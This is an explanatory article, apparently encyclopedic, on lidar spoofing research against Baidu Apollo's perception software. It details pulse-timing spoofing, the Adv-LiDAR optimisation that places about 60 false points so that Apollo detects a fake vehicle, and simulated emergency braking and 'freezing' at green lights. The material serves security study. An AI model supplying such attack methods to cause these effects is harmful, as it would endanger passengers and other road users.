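# University of Michigan lidar spoofing research on the Baidu Apollo driving software

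## How Apollo turns laser echoes into obstacles

Apollo is open-source driving software from the Chinese technology company Baidu. It depends heavily on lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the echoes of its own laser pulses. From 2019 to 2023, researchers at the University of Michigan and their partners studied lidar spoofing, which means sending laser pulses into a lidar so that it records echoes from places where nothing reflected its light. They showed that spoofing could cause Apollo to detect nonexistent vehicles and miss real obstacles.

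The research groups of Z. Morley Mao and Kevin Fu, both professors of electrical engineering and computer science at Michigan, did the work. Their main outside partner in the early studies was Qi Alfred Chen of the University of California, Irvine. The project page, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based AV Perception*, also lists Sara Rampazzi, then a research investigator at Michigan, and Yulong Cao, a doctoral student and first author of the 2019 paper.

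Apollo's installation guide describes the code as a platform on which Baidu's partners in the car industry can build their own self-driving systems. By 2019 the project had more than 100 partners and production agreements with firms including Volvo and Ford (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*). Baidu also runs robotaxis under the Apollo name, but commercial deployments add security defences to the public code, according to a disclaimer in Apollo's code repository.

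### Measuring distance with light

The lidars in the early studies carry a column of lasers on a spinning head, each laser paired with a detector. In the manual for its 16-laser model, Velodyne (2018), the manufacturer, gives a firing rate of about 18,000 pulses per second for each laser. The sensor registers the time and direction of every pulse, and then the arrival time and strength of the echo. Since the light travels out and back, the distance *d* is half the path it covers in the elapsed time *t*, with *c* the speed of light:

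*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

A laser pulse travels 20 m to reach an object 10 m away and return. At 300 million metres per second, the trip takes about 67 nanoseconds, and each nanosecond of timing error moves the measured point by 15 cm. The distance and firing direction determine the point's position in space, and the strength of the echo determines its brightness value, or intensity. All the points from one scan form a point cloud.

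This calculation does not account for the light's source. If a pulse from another laser reaches the detector during the period when it can receive an echo, the sensor can record a point at the distance calculated from the elapsed time.

The lasers fire at fixed angles, so the gap between neighbouring beams doubles each time the distance doubles. Because the beams spread both vertically and horizontally, the number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. Corral-Soto, Grandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving LiDAR 3D Object Detection via Range-based Point Cloud Density Optimization*, counted about 2,000 to 5,000 points on cars within 10 m of the sensor, and only 30 to 100 on cars 40 to 50 m away. Under the square law, the count would fall 81-fold between 5 m and 45 m, which is not far from the measured drop. Scans in *3D Object Detection From LiDAR Data Using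 Distance Dependent Feature Extraction* (2020) show that a car at 43 m can be "barely distinguishable" even with a 64-beam sensor.

Nearby objects can also look sparse, usually because of occlusion. A solid object blocks laser beams, which hides its own interior and whatever lies behind it. In *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) drove a car behind a stationary one in view of four roadside lidars. At the worst moments, the 16-beam and 32-beam sensors returned between a few and about a dozen points from the hidden car. A detector for real roads therefore has to accept some very sparse clusters of points as vehicles.

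### The two Velodyne sensors

Cao and colleagues fired their laser indoors at a VLP-16, a 16-beam lidar also sold as the Puck. Their road scans came from a 64-beam lidar, the HDL-64E S3, which Baidu's Apollo team had used to record 30 seconds of driving in Sunnyvale, California. Apollo's *Installation guide of Velodyne HDL64E-S3* names the HDL-64E S3 as the sensor Apollo uses and recommends mounting it at least 1.8 m above the ground. Apollo's *Installation guide of the Puck Series LiDAR (and HDL32)* covers the VLP-16. The figures below come from the manufacturer's data sheets, Velodyne's *Puck* (2019) and *HDL-64E S3*. The last three rows are calculations from them, for a sensor 1.8 m above the ground and a car 1.5 m tall.

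| | VLP-16 | HDL-64E S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Beams | 16 | 64 |
| Vertical field of view | +15° to −15° | +2° to −24.9° |
| Vertical spacing of beams | 2° | 0.4° |
| Horizontal spacing of points | 0.1° to 0.4° | 0.08° to 0.35° |
| Range | 100 m | 120 m |
| Points per second, one echo per pulse | about 300,000 | about 1,300,000 |
| Points per scan at ten scans a second | about 30,000 | about 130,000 |
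| Beams that cross a car 10 m away | about 4 | about 21 |
| Beams that cross a car 40 m away | about 1 | about 5 |

The gap is due partly to the number of beams and partly to where they point. The VLP-16 points half of its beams above the horizon, where there are few cars, while the HDL-64E points nearly all of them at the road. Cui and colleagues measured the same effect on another maker's sensors. The 80-beam and 128-beam lidars they tested put almost the same number of points on a car, because the 48 extra beams all pointed upwards. The 16-beam lidar, whose beams were evenly spaced, put at least 40 points on a car only within about 20 m.

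Cao and colleagues chose the VLP-16 because it works with Apollo and has the same design principle as the HDL-64E. They ran their 2019 laser experiments only on the VLP-16 and concluded from this similarity that the same attacks would extend to the larger HDL-64E.

### From point cloud to obstacle list

The perception pipeline is the series of software steps that turns sensor data into a list of obstacles. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020), the Michigan team's follow-up study, reports that the 2019 attack targeted the neural network of Apollo 2.5. The driving tests ran on Apollo 3.0. Apollo's documentation describes the pipeline's steps and their default settings in *3D Obstacle Perception*.

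Apollo first removes points that are not over the road. It holds a detailed map in which polygons outline road surfaces and junctions. The software divides the area around the car into a grid of 25 cm squares, marks the squares inside the polygons, and keeps only the points in marked squares. This removes buildings and trees, but a false point above the road passes because the filter checks only its position on the map. Cao and colleagues write that only the remaining points go to the neural network. The documentation lists a default setting that instead computes the network's input from the full point cloud, but this makes little difference for a false obstacle on the road. Lidar software may also drop echoes from very close to the sensor, and this minimum-distance filter becomes important in the later removal attacks.

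Next the software flattens the scan. It looks straight down on the area up to 60 m from the sensor in each direction and divides it into 512 by 512 cells, which makes each cell about 23 cm square. A car 3.9 m long and 1.6 m wide covers a little over 110 of the 262,144 cells. For each cell the software computes eight numbers:

- the height of the highest point
- the intensity of the highest point
- the mean height of the points
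- the mean intensity of the points
- the number of points
- the direction of the cell's centre from the sensor
- the distance of the cell's centre from the sensor
- a flag for whether the cell contains any points

A bird's-eye-view model is a detector that flattens the point cloud into a grid seen from above before analysing it. In Apollo's grid, each cell's direction and distance are fixed, so only the other six features depend on the scan.

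The result resembles an image with eight colour channels, and a convolutional neural network, the standard kind for image recognition, processes it much as it would a photograph. The network first shrinks the grid to pick up larger patterns and then expands it back to full size. For every cell it outputs:

- objectness, the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle
- positiveness, a confidence score for the detection
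- a centre offset, which points towards the predicted centre of the obstacle
- the predicted height of the obstacle
- the probability of each class, such as vehicle or pedestrian

Ordinary program code then turns these predictions into objects. It ignores cells whose objectness is below 0.5. It links each remaining cell to the cell its centre offset points to, and each connected group of cells becomes a candidate obstacle. The code discards candidates whose average positiveness is 0.1 or less. It also removes points more than 0.5 m above the predicted height and drops candidates with fewer than three points. The class with the highest average probability becomes the obstacle's type.

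These settings are permissive, and a three-point minimum excludes almost nothing. Low thresholds reduce the risk of missing a real obstacle but cause more false alarms.

A box builder then fits a rectangular box around the points of each surviving candidate. A lidar detects only the near surfaces of a car, so the builder tries each edge of the visible outline as one side of the box and keeps the box with the smallest area. The tracker matches these boxes to those from earlier scans using features such as position, direction of travel, size and number of points. It estimates each object's speed from its movement between scans. If an object has no earlier match, the tracker starts a new track for it.

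Apollo also merges the lidar tracks with radar detections. According to the documentation, an object stays on the merged list as long as at least one sensor's result for it remains, which suggests that a missing radar detection would not by itself remove a lidar obstacle.

The rest of the software acts on the list of obstacles. In Apollo's description of version 3.0, a lidar frame arrives every 100 milliseconds. The prediction module estimates where each obstacle will move, the planning module computes a path that avoids a collision, and the control module converts the path into throttle, brake and steering commands. The planning module receives obstacles rather than raw points, so it has little means of detecting a false entry.

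This is why the Michigan team concentrated on the front-near obstacle, one close enough in front of the car to force an immediate driving decision. Cao and colleagues set the distance at around 5 m, which a car at 50 km/h covers in just over a third of a second.

### What the flattened grid leaves out

In the flattened view from above, a car has the same size at any distance and objects rarely overlap, as Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) point out in *PointPillars*. Flattening also lets Apollo use image-recognition networks, which are fast and well understood. But it loses detail, because each cell reduces a column of points to a few statistics.

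Two cells might each contain four points, all equally bright. In one, the points lie at heights of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.4 m, as they might on the side of a car. In the other, two points lie on the road and two float 1.4 m above it, with nothing between. Both cells have a maximum height of 1.4 m, a mean height of 0.7 m and a count of four, so the network receives identical numbers for them.

Real scans contain many points from the road surface, and Apollo can include these in an obstacle. Cao and colleagues created a fake obstacle with only 20 false points and found that Apollo had assigned 283 points to it, the rest of them reflections from the ground. They concluded that the loss of height information contributed to the attack's success, and proposed either removing ground points before the grid step or giving the network more features per cell. They did not test either fix in that paper, so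 how much the loss of height information contributed remains an open question.

The grid also discards the path of each beam. A lidar point shows that the space between it and the sensor is clear, because the light crossed that space without hitting anything. In Apollo's grid, an empty cell may be open space that beams passed through or hidden space that none reached, and the occupied-or-empty flag is the same for both. Sun and colleagues observe that the view from the sensor's position keeps this information.

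### Voxel-based and point-wise detectors

Two other families of detector appear in the later experiments. Voxel-based models divide space into small volumes and learn how to summarise the points in each one. PointPillars, which Lang and colleagues developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy, uses vertical columns 16 cm wide and learns 64 features per column in place of Apollo's eight fixed statistics. Point-wise models don't use a grid. The network in *PointRCNN* (2018) labels individual points as foreground or background, proposes a box from each foreground point, and refines the boxes in a second stage. In 2020 Sun and colleagues reported that Autoware, the rival open-source driving stack, had adopted PointPillars. Autoware's default has since changed to a model called CenterPoint, and its *reference implementation* now lists a model type named "apollo" among the alternatives. Baidu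 also moved to PointPillars, according to *Lidar Perception*, from the documentation of a later Apollo release. Gopal (2024) reported in *Baidu Apollo Open Platform upgraded to version 10.0* that the platform reached that version in December 2024, so the network of the 2019 study is several generations old.

### Adversarial attacks and the KITTI data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Cao and colleagues start from a standard formulation by the computer scientists Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Given a model *M* and an input *x*, the attacker picks a wrong answer *y′* and searches for an altered input *x′* that solves

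minimise ‖*x* − *x′*‖ subject to *M*(*x′*) = *y′* and *x′* ∈ *X*

The first expression measures the size of the change, and *X* is the set of valid inputs. Attacks on photographs usually aim for a change too small for people to notice. With lidar, the difficulty is mostly in meeting the last condition, because an attacker with a laser cannot write numbers into Apollo's grid and can only add points the equipment can produce. This limit, called the spoofing capability, covers how many false points the equipment can place and over what range of angles and distances. An attack trace is a particular pattern of false points, whether recorded from hardware or computed.

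A white-box attack assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, and a black-box attack assumes none. The 2019 attack was white-box. Cao and colleagues defended this assumption by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer the software. Sun and colleagues thought it might be unrealistic, because very few self-driving companies publish their perception systems. This objection doesn't apply to the released Apollo code, which anyone can download, but it matters a good deal for any claim about other cars.

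The attack success rate is the share of tested scans in which the attack produces its intended detection error. For the 2019 evaluation, the researchers made each tested scan by digitally merging an attack trace into a recorded road scan. A rate of 75% means that three in four of these edited scans produced a false obstacle. The rate does not measure the chance that a roadside laser would stop a passing car, which also depends on aim, movement and the behaviour of the real sensor.

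Many of the later tests use KITTI, a public dataset of recorded road scenes with labelled vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It pairs camera images with scans from a 64-beam Velodyne lidar and contains 7,481 samples for development and 7,518 for testing. Researchers commonly split the development samples into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. A detected car counts as correct only if the volume its box shares with the labelled box is more than 70% of the volume the two boxes cover together. KITTI grades objects as easy, moderate or hard by how much of them is hidden or cut off at the edge of the view.

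KITTI's labels cover only objects visible in the camera image, so by convention researchers use only the lidar points within the camera's view. Because Apollo's labelling scheme differs from KITTI's, Sun and colleagues used the Apollo 5.0 network as Baidu had released it, but trained PointPillars and PointRCNN on KITTI themselves.

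## 2015 to 2019: false points that Apollo ignored

Researchers had been spoofing lidar for four years when the Michigan team published its attack on Apollo in 2019. One earlier group had created false points farther away than the attacker, and another had brought them closer. Neither had run its false points through the perception pipeline of a self-driving car. Cao and colleagues began by running that test on Apollo.

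### Copies of a wall

*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, a 2015 paper by Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, described an attack on the ibeo LUX 3, a four-layer lidar with a range of up to 200 m. The researchers used only cheap, widely available hardware and worked indoors, with the sensor facing a wall 1 m away. Their equipment picked up the lidar's pulses and sent similar ones back. The lidar then recorded echoes at 20 m and 50 m, where there was nothing. Its pulses carried no identifying code, so it could not distinguish the attacker's light from its own.

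Adding a delay let the researchers choose where the false echoes appeared. In one run they produced a copy of the wall at about 50 m, and in another, copies at 40, 50 and 70 m.

The ibeo sensor's own tracking software, which groups points into objects and labels them, classified the copies as "Unknown big" and sometimes as "Car". It could not follow them for long, and gave one false wall three different object numbers in less than half a second. *Practical cyber-attacks on autonomous vehicles* (Stottelaar, 2015) described the experiments as laboratory proofs of concept. The team had no complete vehicle system on which to check how a car would react.

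The nearest false echoes were 20 m from the sensor, even without a deliberate delay. Petit and colleagues blamed a 64-nanosecond lag in their cables and circuits, although over a round trip this accounts for only about 10 m. They argued that distant false objects could still be dangerous, because a car at high speed covers 40 m in about a second.

Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, was less worried. In Robohub's *Tricking LIDAR and robocars* (2015), he wrote that most self-driving cars did not use the sensor maker's software, and that throwing a ball onto the road would also make a car brake. He suggested randomly varying the timing of the lidar's pulses by a few nanoseconds, so that a false object would break up into noise.

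### Why a predictable lidar is easier to fool

Spoofing of this kind has three steps: detect the lidar's pulse, wait, and answer with another pulse. Suppose the attacker is at distance *a* from the lidar and waits for a time *τ* before answering. The lidar's pulse travels *a* to reach the attacker, and the answer travels the same distance back. The lidar therefore computes a distance of

*d* = *a* + *c* × *τ* / 2

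where *c* is the speed of light. With no wait at all, the false point appears at the attacker's own position, and any wait moves it farther away. To place a point closer than the attacker, *τ* would have to be negative. An attacker 12 m away who wanted a false point at 5 m would have to answer about 47 nanoseconds before the pulse arrived.

This explains the limit on the 2015 attack. The limit made the attack less useful, because the attacker's equipment was a solid object in the same direction as the false one and closer to the car.

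In *Illusion and Dazzle* (2017), Shin, Kim and colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology overcame the limit by predicting when the lidar would fire. They chose the Velodyne VLP-16, which fires its lasers in the same order and at the same intervals on every turn. An attacker who detects one pulse can therefore predict when later pulses will leave the sensor, and can send a fake return timed for a pulse that has not yet arrived.

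The laser's predictable firing pattern also lets the attacker choose the direction of a false point. The sensor assigns each echo to the laser that has just fired, so the attacker sets the point's height and horizontal angle by choosing which firing to respond to. Finer changes in timing set its distance.

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) calls this synchronised spoofing. It classes the 2015 relay attack as unsynchronised because the attack only reacts to pulses and needs no knowledge of the scan pattern.

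Templeton's random timing would hinder an attacker who has to predict the next pulse, but it should do little against one who waits for each pulse and returns it late. Shin and colleagues thought small random changes in the interval between pulses were the most cost-effective protection against false points nearer than the attacker. They also considered giving every pulse a random shape and rejecting echoes that did not match, but noted that an attacker could still create false points beyond their own position. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or mark them.

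### Ten points on a VLP-16

With their equipment 12 m from the VLP-16, Shin and colleagues placed up to ten false points at once between the equipment and the sensor. The points lay in a single horizontal row about 2° wide.

The width depends partly on the sensor. A detector on a spinning head can register the attacker's light only while it faces roughly toward it. The head turns only 0.0048° while light travels 100 m and back, so in principle the detector needs only a very narrow view, but the VLP-16 accepted the attack laser over about 2°. Narrowing that view would shrink the area where false points can appear, but it would also make the sensor less sensitive to real echoes.

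Shin and colleagues argued that even ten points could be dangerous. At 55 m, an object 2° wide would measure 1.9 m across, about the width of a car. The braking distance at 60 mph is also 55 m, so a self-driving car travelling at that speed would have to brake at once, without time to check whether the object was real.

The argument depends on the car's software treating the row of points as an object. This could happen at 55 m, since real cars at 40 to 50 m may return only 30 to 100 points. But Shin and colleagues did not test it, because Velodyne supplied no recognition software with its sensors and the researchers had no suitable alternative.

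### The Michigan measurements

Cao and colleagues repeated the 2017 attack on a VLP-16 indoors. With a faster-firing laser and better focusing, they placed false points on all 16 of the sensor's beams, across a horizontal angle of 8°, at distances of more than 10 m. They could create about 100 points in total.

Only about 60 of these were stable. The attack beam was strongest at its centre, so the reliable points fell on the middle eight to ten beams, while points towards the edge appeared only intermittently. The team took 60 points as the upper limit of its spoofing capability. It also defined weaker cases of 20 and 40 points to represent an attacker with a slower laser or cruder optics.

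The researchers could change the distance and height of the points, and their horizontal position within the 8° window. Moving the equipment around the lidar would move the window.

This was a large improvement on ten points in a row, but the points were still sparse compared with those from a solid object. Even at its coarsest horizontal spacing of 0.4°, a VLP-16 takes 320 measurements across 8°, and a surface filling that whole area could return a point for each one.

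### Three blind tests

The researchers next asked whether Apollo would detect an obstacle if they gave it false points without designing the pattern around its neural network, a method they called blind spoofing.

Because the laser experiments took place indoors, the researchers added the false points to Baidu's Sunnyvale scans and ran Apollo's perception software on the result. They took the measurements with real hardware but carried out the attack on Apollo entirely on a computer.

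The merging was also a simplification. The researchers added points from a 16-beam sensor to scans from a 64-beam sensor and left the genuine points in place. A VLP-16 set to report one echo per pulse would record the false echo or the genuine one in a given direction, but not both.

The team inserted unmodified attack traces from the laser experiments, some from Shin and colleagues and others from the denser Michigan reproduction. Apollo did not report a false obstacle for any of them.

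The team then tested whether the position of the points was the problem by inserting its own traces at 100 angles sampled from the full circle around the car. Apollo again reported nothing. Some of these positions may have been off the road, where Apollo's map filter would have removed the points before detection.

For the last test, the team generated 100 random patterns on a computer. Each had 160 points, ten on each of 16 beams, and each point was at a random distance of 4 to 6 m from the car. The patterns had more points than the laser equipment could create and were at the distance of a front-near obstacle. None of them produced an obstacle.

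If the patterns were independent random draws, a hundred failures would be statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. Random distances also give a ragged cloud of points up to 2 m deep, while the back of a car is nearly flat. The test is therefore weak evidence about carefully chosen shapes.

### Why Apollo saw nothing

Cao and colleagues offered two possible reasons: the false points covered too narrow an angle, and there were too few of them.

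The angle matters most at close range. At 12 m from the sensor, 8° is wide enough to cover the back of a car 1.6 m across. At 5 m it covers only 70 cm, while the same car fills about 18°. The argument from 2017 also does not apply to a front-near obstacle, because two degrees may span a car at 55 m but only about 17 cm at 5 m.

Sun and colleagues estimated that a real vehicle directly ahead produces about 2,000 points across 15° in the KITTI scans. The spoofed vehicle had 60 points across 8°, about 3% as many points.

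A lidar with more beams makes the shortage of false points worse. A 64-beam sensor fires all its beams in about the time a 16-beam sensor fires 16, so an attack laser that can spoof only 16 beams per cycle leaves the other 48 without false points.

Later work gives this explanation some support. Sato and colleagues improved the equipment until it could inject more than 6,000 points into a VLP-16, and reported that an attacker with such equipment doesn't need to exploit a weakness in the detector to create a false nearby object. With enough points, the false object can look like a real one.

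The number of points and the angle cannot fully explain why Apollo ignored the false points. The arrangement of the points and the network that processed them also mattered. The Michigan team's optimised attack, described in the same 2019 paper, produced fake vehicles with 60 points. Sun and colleagues later found that blind traces, which did poorly on two other detectors, worked much better on the newer Apollo 5.0 network. The equipment could not produce a realistic car, but Apollo sometimes detected a vehicle without one.

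The blind tests did not separate these causes. The team never varied the angle and the number of points separately, and it reported only whether an obstacle appeared at the end of the pipeline. All the traces had far more than the three points Apollo requires of a candidate obstacle, so that minimum alone is unlikely to explain the failures. The network may have given the cells too low a probability of belonging to an obstacle, or a later confidence check may have removed the candidates.

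Members of the Michigan group wrote in The Conversation article *Autonomous vehicles can be fooled to see nonexistent obstacles* that an attacker who fools the sensor must also fool the machine-learning model that processes its data. In 2015 the ibeo software had sometimes labelled copies of a wall as cars. But Apollo reported no obstacle when it received up to 160 false points a few metres ahead, so controlling a sensor's readings was not yet enough to control what the software perceived.

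## 2019: a fake vehicle from 60 points

After the blind tests failed, Cao and colleagues developed Adv-LiDAR, a method that uses a computer to search for arrangements of false points that Apollo would detect as an obstacle. It takes points that the attack laser had produced in a VLP-16, moves them in software, adds them to a recorded road scan, and uses the output of Apollo's neural network to calculate where to move them next. With 60 false points, it made Apollo detect a vehicle just ahead of the car in about three out of four scans.

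### The optimisation problem

Adv-LiDAR looks for the false points that solve

minimise *L*(*x* ⊕ *t′*; *M*) subject to *t′* ∈ {Φ(*T′*) : *T′* ∈ *A*} and *x* = Φ(*X*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *X* is the recorded road scan, and *T′* is the set of false points.
- Φ is Apollo's preprocessing, which turns points into the flattened grid of features. It produces the grid *x* from the real scan and the grid *t′* from the false points.
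- ⊕ merges the two grids.
- *M* is Apollo's neural network.
- *L* is the loss, a number that falls as the network comes closer to detecting an obstacle at the chosen position.
- *A* is the spoofing capability, here the set of patterns that the laser can produce.

Carlini and Wagner's image attacks minimize the change to the input. Adv-LiDAR's objective has no term for this, so the attack can use any pattern within *A*, however odd it looks, and is limited only by the hardware.

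A standard optimiser needs a gradient, which shows how to change the false points slightly to lower the loss. Apollo's preprocessing and post-processing are ordinary program code and provide no gradient. Cao and colleagues therefore expressed the movement of the false points, the merging of the two grids, and the loss as formulas an optimiser could use. To do this, they needed the network's internal parameters and the code around it.

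### Moving the pattern

Adv-LiDAR represents the laser's control over the false points with three numbers: a rotation *θ* around the lidar, a shift *τ* towards or away from it, and a height scale *s*. A false point that starts *a* metres ahead, *b* metres to the side and at height *h* moves to

*a′* = *a* cos *θ* − *b* sin *θ* + *τ*

*b′* = *a* sin *θ* + *b* cos *θ*

*h′* = *s* × *h*

Each point keeps the same brightness. All the points in a trace share the same *θ*, *τ* and *s*, so the pattern turns, slides and stretches vertically as a unit.

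This is much less freedom than the laser equipment allowed, since it could also set the distance of individual points. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that they had used only part of the spoofing capability and might not have found the attack's full potential.

The equations also allow some patterns beyond what the experiments achieved. Moving a pattern closer keeps its width in metres but increases the angle it fills. A pattern 1.4 m wide fills 8° at 10 m and about 16° at 5 m, twice the angle the laser covered in the experiments. Scaling the height can also move points off the fixed directions of the sensor's beams. In 2020, Sun and colleagues added a step that moved each false point to the nearest beam direction and trimmed the trace to fit the attack's measured capability.

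During the search, the software moves the flattened grid of false points instead of the 3D points. A shift is rarely a whole number of cells, so the software blends the values of the four nearest cells according to their distance. If the grid slides sideways by a quarter of a cell, for example, each new value is 75% of one old cell and 25% of its neighbour. A small movement then causes a small change in the input, which gives the optimiser a gradient to follow. After the search, the software applies the final *θ*, *τ* and *s* to the original 3D points and adds the transformed points to the road scan.

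### Merging false and real points in a cell

The two grids cannot simply be summed, because some of their features are averages and maximums. Suppose a cell contains *n*₁ real points with mean height *m*₁ and maximum height *k*₁, and the attack adds *n*₂ false points with mean height *m*₂ and maximum height *k*₂. The merged cell has

number of points = *n*₁ + *n*₂

mean height = (*n*₁*m*₁ + *n*₂*m*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

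maximum height = the larger of *k*₁ and *k*₂

Mean intensity follows the same rule as mean height. The intensity of the highest point comes from whichever set contains that point. The other features are fixed or follow from the number of points.

The table shows an example with invented numbers. The cell contains ten points from the road surface, and the attack adds three false points 1.2 m above the ground.

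| | Ground points | False points | Merged cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of points | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Mean height | 0.1 m | 1.2 m | 0.35 m |
| Maximum height | 0.15 m | 1.2 m | 1.2 m |

The false points make up less than a quarter of the points in the merged cell, but they determine its maximum height and the intensity of its highest point, and they raise its mean height to three and a half times the original. These values do not measure the gap between the road and the false points.

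### How 20 false points became 283

The same example helps explain why Apollo assigned 283 points to a fake obstacle that Cao and colleagues made from 20 false points. Once the network has marked a cell as part of an obstacle, the software collects the points in that cell from the point cloud. It removes points that are too high, but Apollo's documentation lists no similar check for points at road level. In the example cell, the obstacle would therefore include the ten ground points as well as the three false ones.

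In the reported case, 263 real points joined 20 false ones, or about 13 for each false point, compared with only about three in the invented cell. The higher ratio could arise if most of the false points landed in separate cells that already contained many ground points, or if the network also marked nearby cells that contained only road. Both are possible because Apollo's clustering accepts any occupied cell with a high enough objectness.

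A higher minimum number of points would not necessarily stop the attack. A minimum of 100 would reject an obstacle made of 20 false points alone, but it would accept the one with 283 points.

Apollo collects the extra ground points only after the network has marked the cells, so they do not explain why the network detected an obstacle. The loss of height information lets a few high points change the features of a cell full of road points during detection, and it later leads the software to collect whole cells, including their road points.

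### A loss built from two network outputs

Apollo accepts or rejects a candidate obstacle by its objectness and positiveness, so Cao and colleagues built these two outputs into the loss:

*L* = Σ (1 − positiveness × objectness) × *G*

The sum runs over all the cells in the grid. *G* is a bell-shaped weight that peaks at the target position, so an obstacle elsewhere on the road does little to lower the loss.

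In another invented example, a cell with an objectness of 0.2 and a positiveness of 0.1 contributes 0.98 times its weight. If the attack raises these outputs to 0.8 and 0.6, the contribution falls to 0.52 times the weight.

A low loss makes an obstacle more likely but does not guarantee one, because the formula leaves out Apollo's thresholds and the step that groups cells into objects. The formula also leaves out the type of obstacle, and the researchers did not aim for a particular type, but Apollo classified the false obstacle as a vehicle in every successful attack.

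### Why an ordinary optimiser gets stuck

The team first used Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts its step size as it runs. Adam starts from one combination of rotation, shift and height scale and repeatedly moves in the direction that seems to lower the loss.

The optimisation often failed. When the researchers plotted the loss against rotation and shift, the surface was noisy at a small scale and nearly flat at a large scale. An optimiser that takes short steps gets stuck in the nearest local minimum. Longer steps can get past these minima, but the local slope often points the wrong way.

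The grid is a likely source of the noise. A shift of about 23 cm moves each false point into the next cell, where it merges with a different set of real points. The limits on the attack probably make the problem worse. An image attack can adjust thousands of pixels separately, but Adv-LiDAR can change only three numbers, so it has few ways to move away from a poor solution.

Carlini and Wagner had dealt with a similar problem by starting from several points. Cao and colleagues spread their starting points systematically over the target area. They calculated which rotations and shifts would place the pattern there, took *n* evenly spaced values of each, and ran the optimiser from all *n*² combinations. The sampling covers the large flat surface, and the optimiser makes small adjustments around each starting point.

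This is practical because the search has few variables. If each of the 60 points had its own distance, trying ten values for each would require 10⁶⁰ starting points.

### Results on 300 scans

Cao and colleagues tested the attack on 300 scans from Baidu's 30-second recording in Sunnyvale. They counted the attack as successful when Apollo detected an obstacle 2 to 8 m ahead, measured from the front of the car to the rear of the false obstacle.

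At ten scans a second, a 30-second recording contains about 300 scans, so the team used essentially all of it. The sample is one short drive, and neighbouring scans show almost the same scene. It is good evidence of how the attack performs on those local roads, but weaker evidence for motorways, hills or heavy traffic.

With 60 false points and a search that used sampling, the attack succeeded about 75% of the time. Sampling raised the average success rate across traces of 20, 40 and 60 points from 18.9% with the ordinary optimiser to 43.3%. A rate of 75% at 60 points implies an average of about 27% at 20 and 40 points, so the attack was much weaker with the cruder equipment that the smaller traces represent.

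Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The paper's introduction gives an average success rate of 30% for the ordinary optimiser, not 18.9%. The project page, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based AV Perception*, repeats the 30% figure and also describes the 75% as an average. The discrepancy may arise because the 30% and 75% figures cover only attacks with 60 points.

The paper also gives the improvement from 18.9% to 43.3% as 2.65-fold, but the ratio of these averages is 2.29. The authors may have calculated a separate ratio for each number of points and averaged the three ratios. Neither discrepancy affects the main result at 60 points, but the size of the gain from sampling is uncertain.

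### Reusing a trace on later scans

The search fits each trace to one scan. On a real road, the scene would have changed by the time an attacker had computed the trace and fired the laser. To see how much this mattered, the team added each successful trace, unchanged, to the next 15 scans, which cover about 1.5 seconds.

Traces with 60 points had an average success rate of more than 75% over these later scans. Traces with fewer points generally did worse. Sun and colleagues noted that the rate fell as the scene became less like the original scan, and they listed this dependence on a single scan as one of the attack's weaknesses.

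The test began only with traces that had already succeeded, so the figure measures how long a working trace remains useful. It does not include the scans for which the search found no working trace.

The false points also stayed in the same position relative to the car in every scan. A car travelling at 43 km/h covers about 18 m in 1.5 seconds. A roadside laser would have to track the lidar over that distance and keep adjusting the false points, which the researchers assumed it could do.

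### Variation in the laser equipment

The attack laser does not produce exactly the same points each time. The researchers computed a successful rotation, shift and height scale for one recorded trace, then used the laser to record five more traces. They applied the same three numbers to the new traces and merged each one with the original road scan.

The average success rates were 87% with 20 points, 82% with 40 and 90% with 60, so small variations in the equipment's output did not usually make the attack fail. The 87% is far above the success rate for 20 points in the main evaluation, so these percentages, too, seem to describe how well a successful solution works on new data.

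This test is the closest link between the optimised attack and the hardware. The five new traces included real variation in the laser and the sensor. But after recording the points, the team still used software to move them and merge them with the road scan.

### Two driving decisions in Sim-control

The team tested how the false vehicle would affect driving by running Apollo 3.0 in Sim-control, Baidu's tool for replaying recorded sensor data and watching the software's decisions. They used a continuous series of altered scans in which the attack had already succeeded, so the simulations show how Apollo responds when it keeps detecting the false vehicle, but not when it detects it only some of the time.

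In the first case, the car was moving at 43 km/h when the fake vehicle appeared in front of it. Apollo braked, and the simulated speed dropped to zero within a second. Cao and colleagues warned that braking this hard could injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision.

In the second case, the car was waiting at a red light. When the light turned green, the false vehicle was still in front of it, and the car did not move. The researchers called this an "AV freezing attack" and suggested that someone could use it to block traffic. The attacker also would not have to track a moving lidar, because the car would be stationary.

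Apollo can drive around obstacles, but the false vehicle was too close. By default, the software passes a stationary obstacle only if it has at least 15 m of room. The minimum distance for overtaking depends on the relative speed of the two vehicles. With an obstacle only a few metres ahead, Apollo stopped in both cases.

*Driverless Cars Face Laser Sabotage*, a news report in Communications of the ACM, also raised the possibility that a false obstacle could make a car swerve off the road, but neither simulation produced a swerve.

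Sim-control does not model vehicle physics, such as the effects of tyres, brakes and the car's weight. Apollo's code documentation for version 6.0 describes it as a simulation of "perfect control" that places the car at the position and speed set by the planning module.

The first result shows the effect of this simplification, because slowing from 43 km/h to zero in one second requires a deceleration of about 12 m/s². That is 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity, more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. In 2017, Shin and colleagues used a braking distance of 55 m from 60 mph, which corresponds to about 6.5 m/s². At that rate, the car would need 1.8 seconds and 11 m to stop, so it would pass the spot where the false vehicle first appeared.

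The simulated stop is good evidence that a false vehicle can make Apollo's planning module command emergency braking. It cannot show how a real car would brake, or whether a driver behind it could avoid a collision. The frozen-car result depends less on physics, because the software only has to decide whether to start moving.

### Limits of the attack

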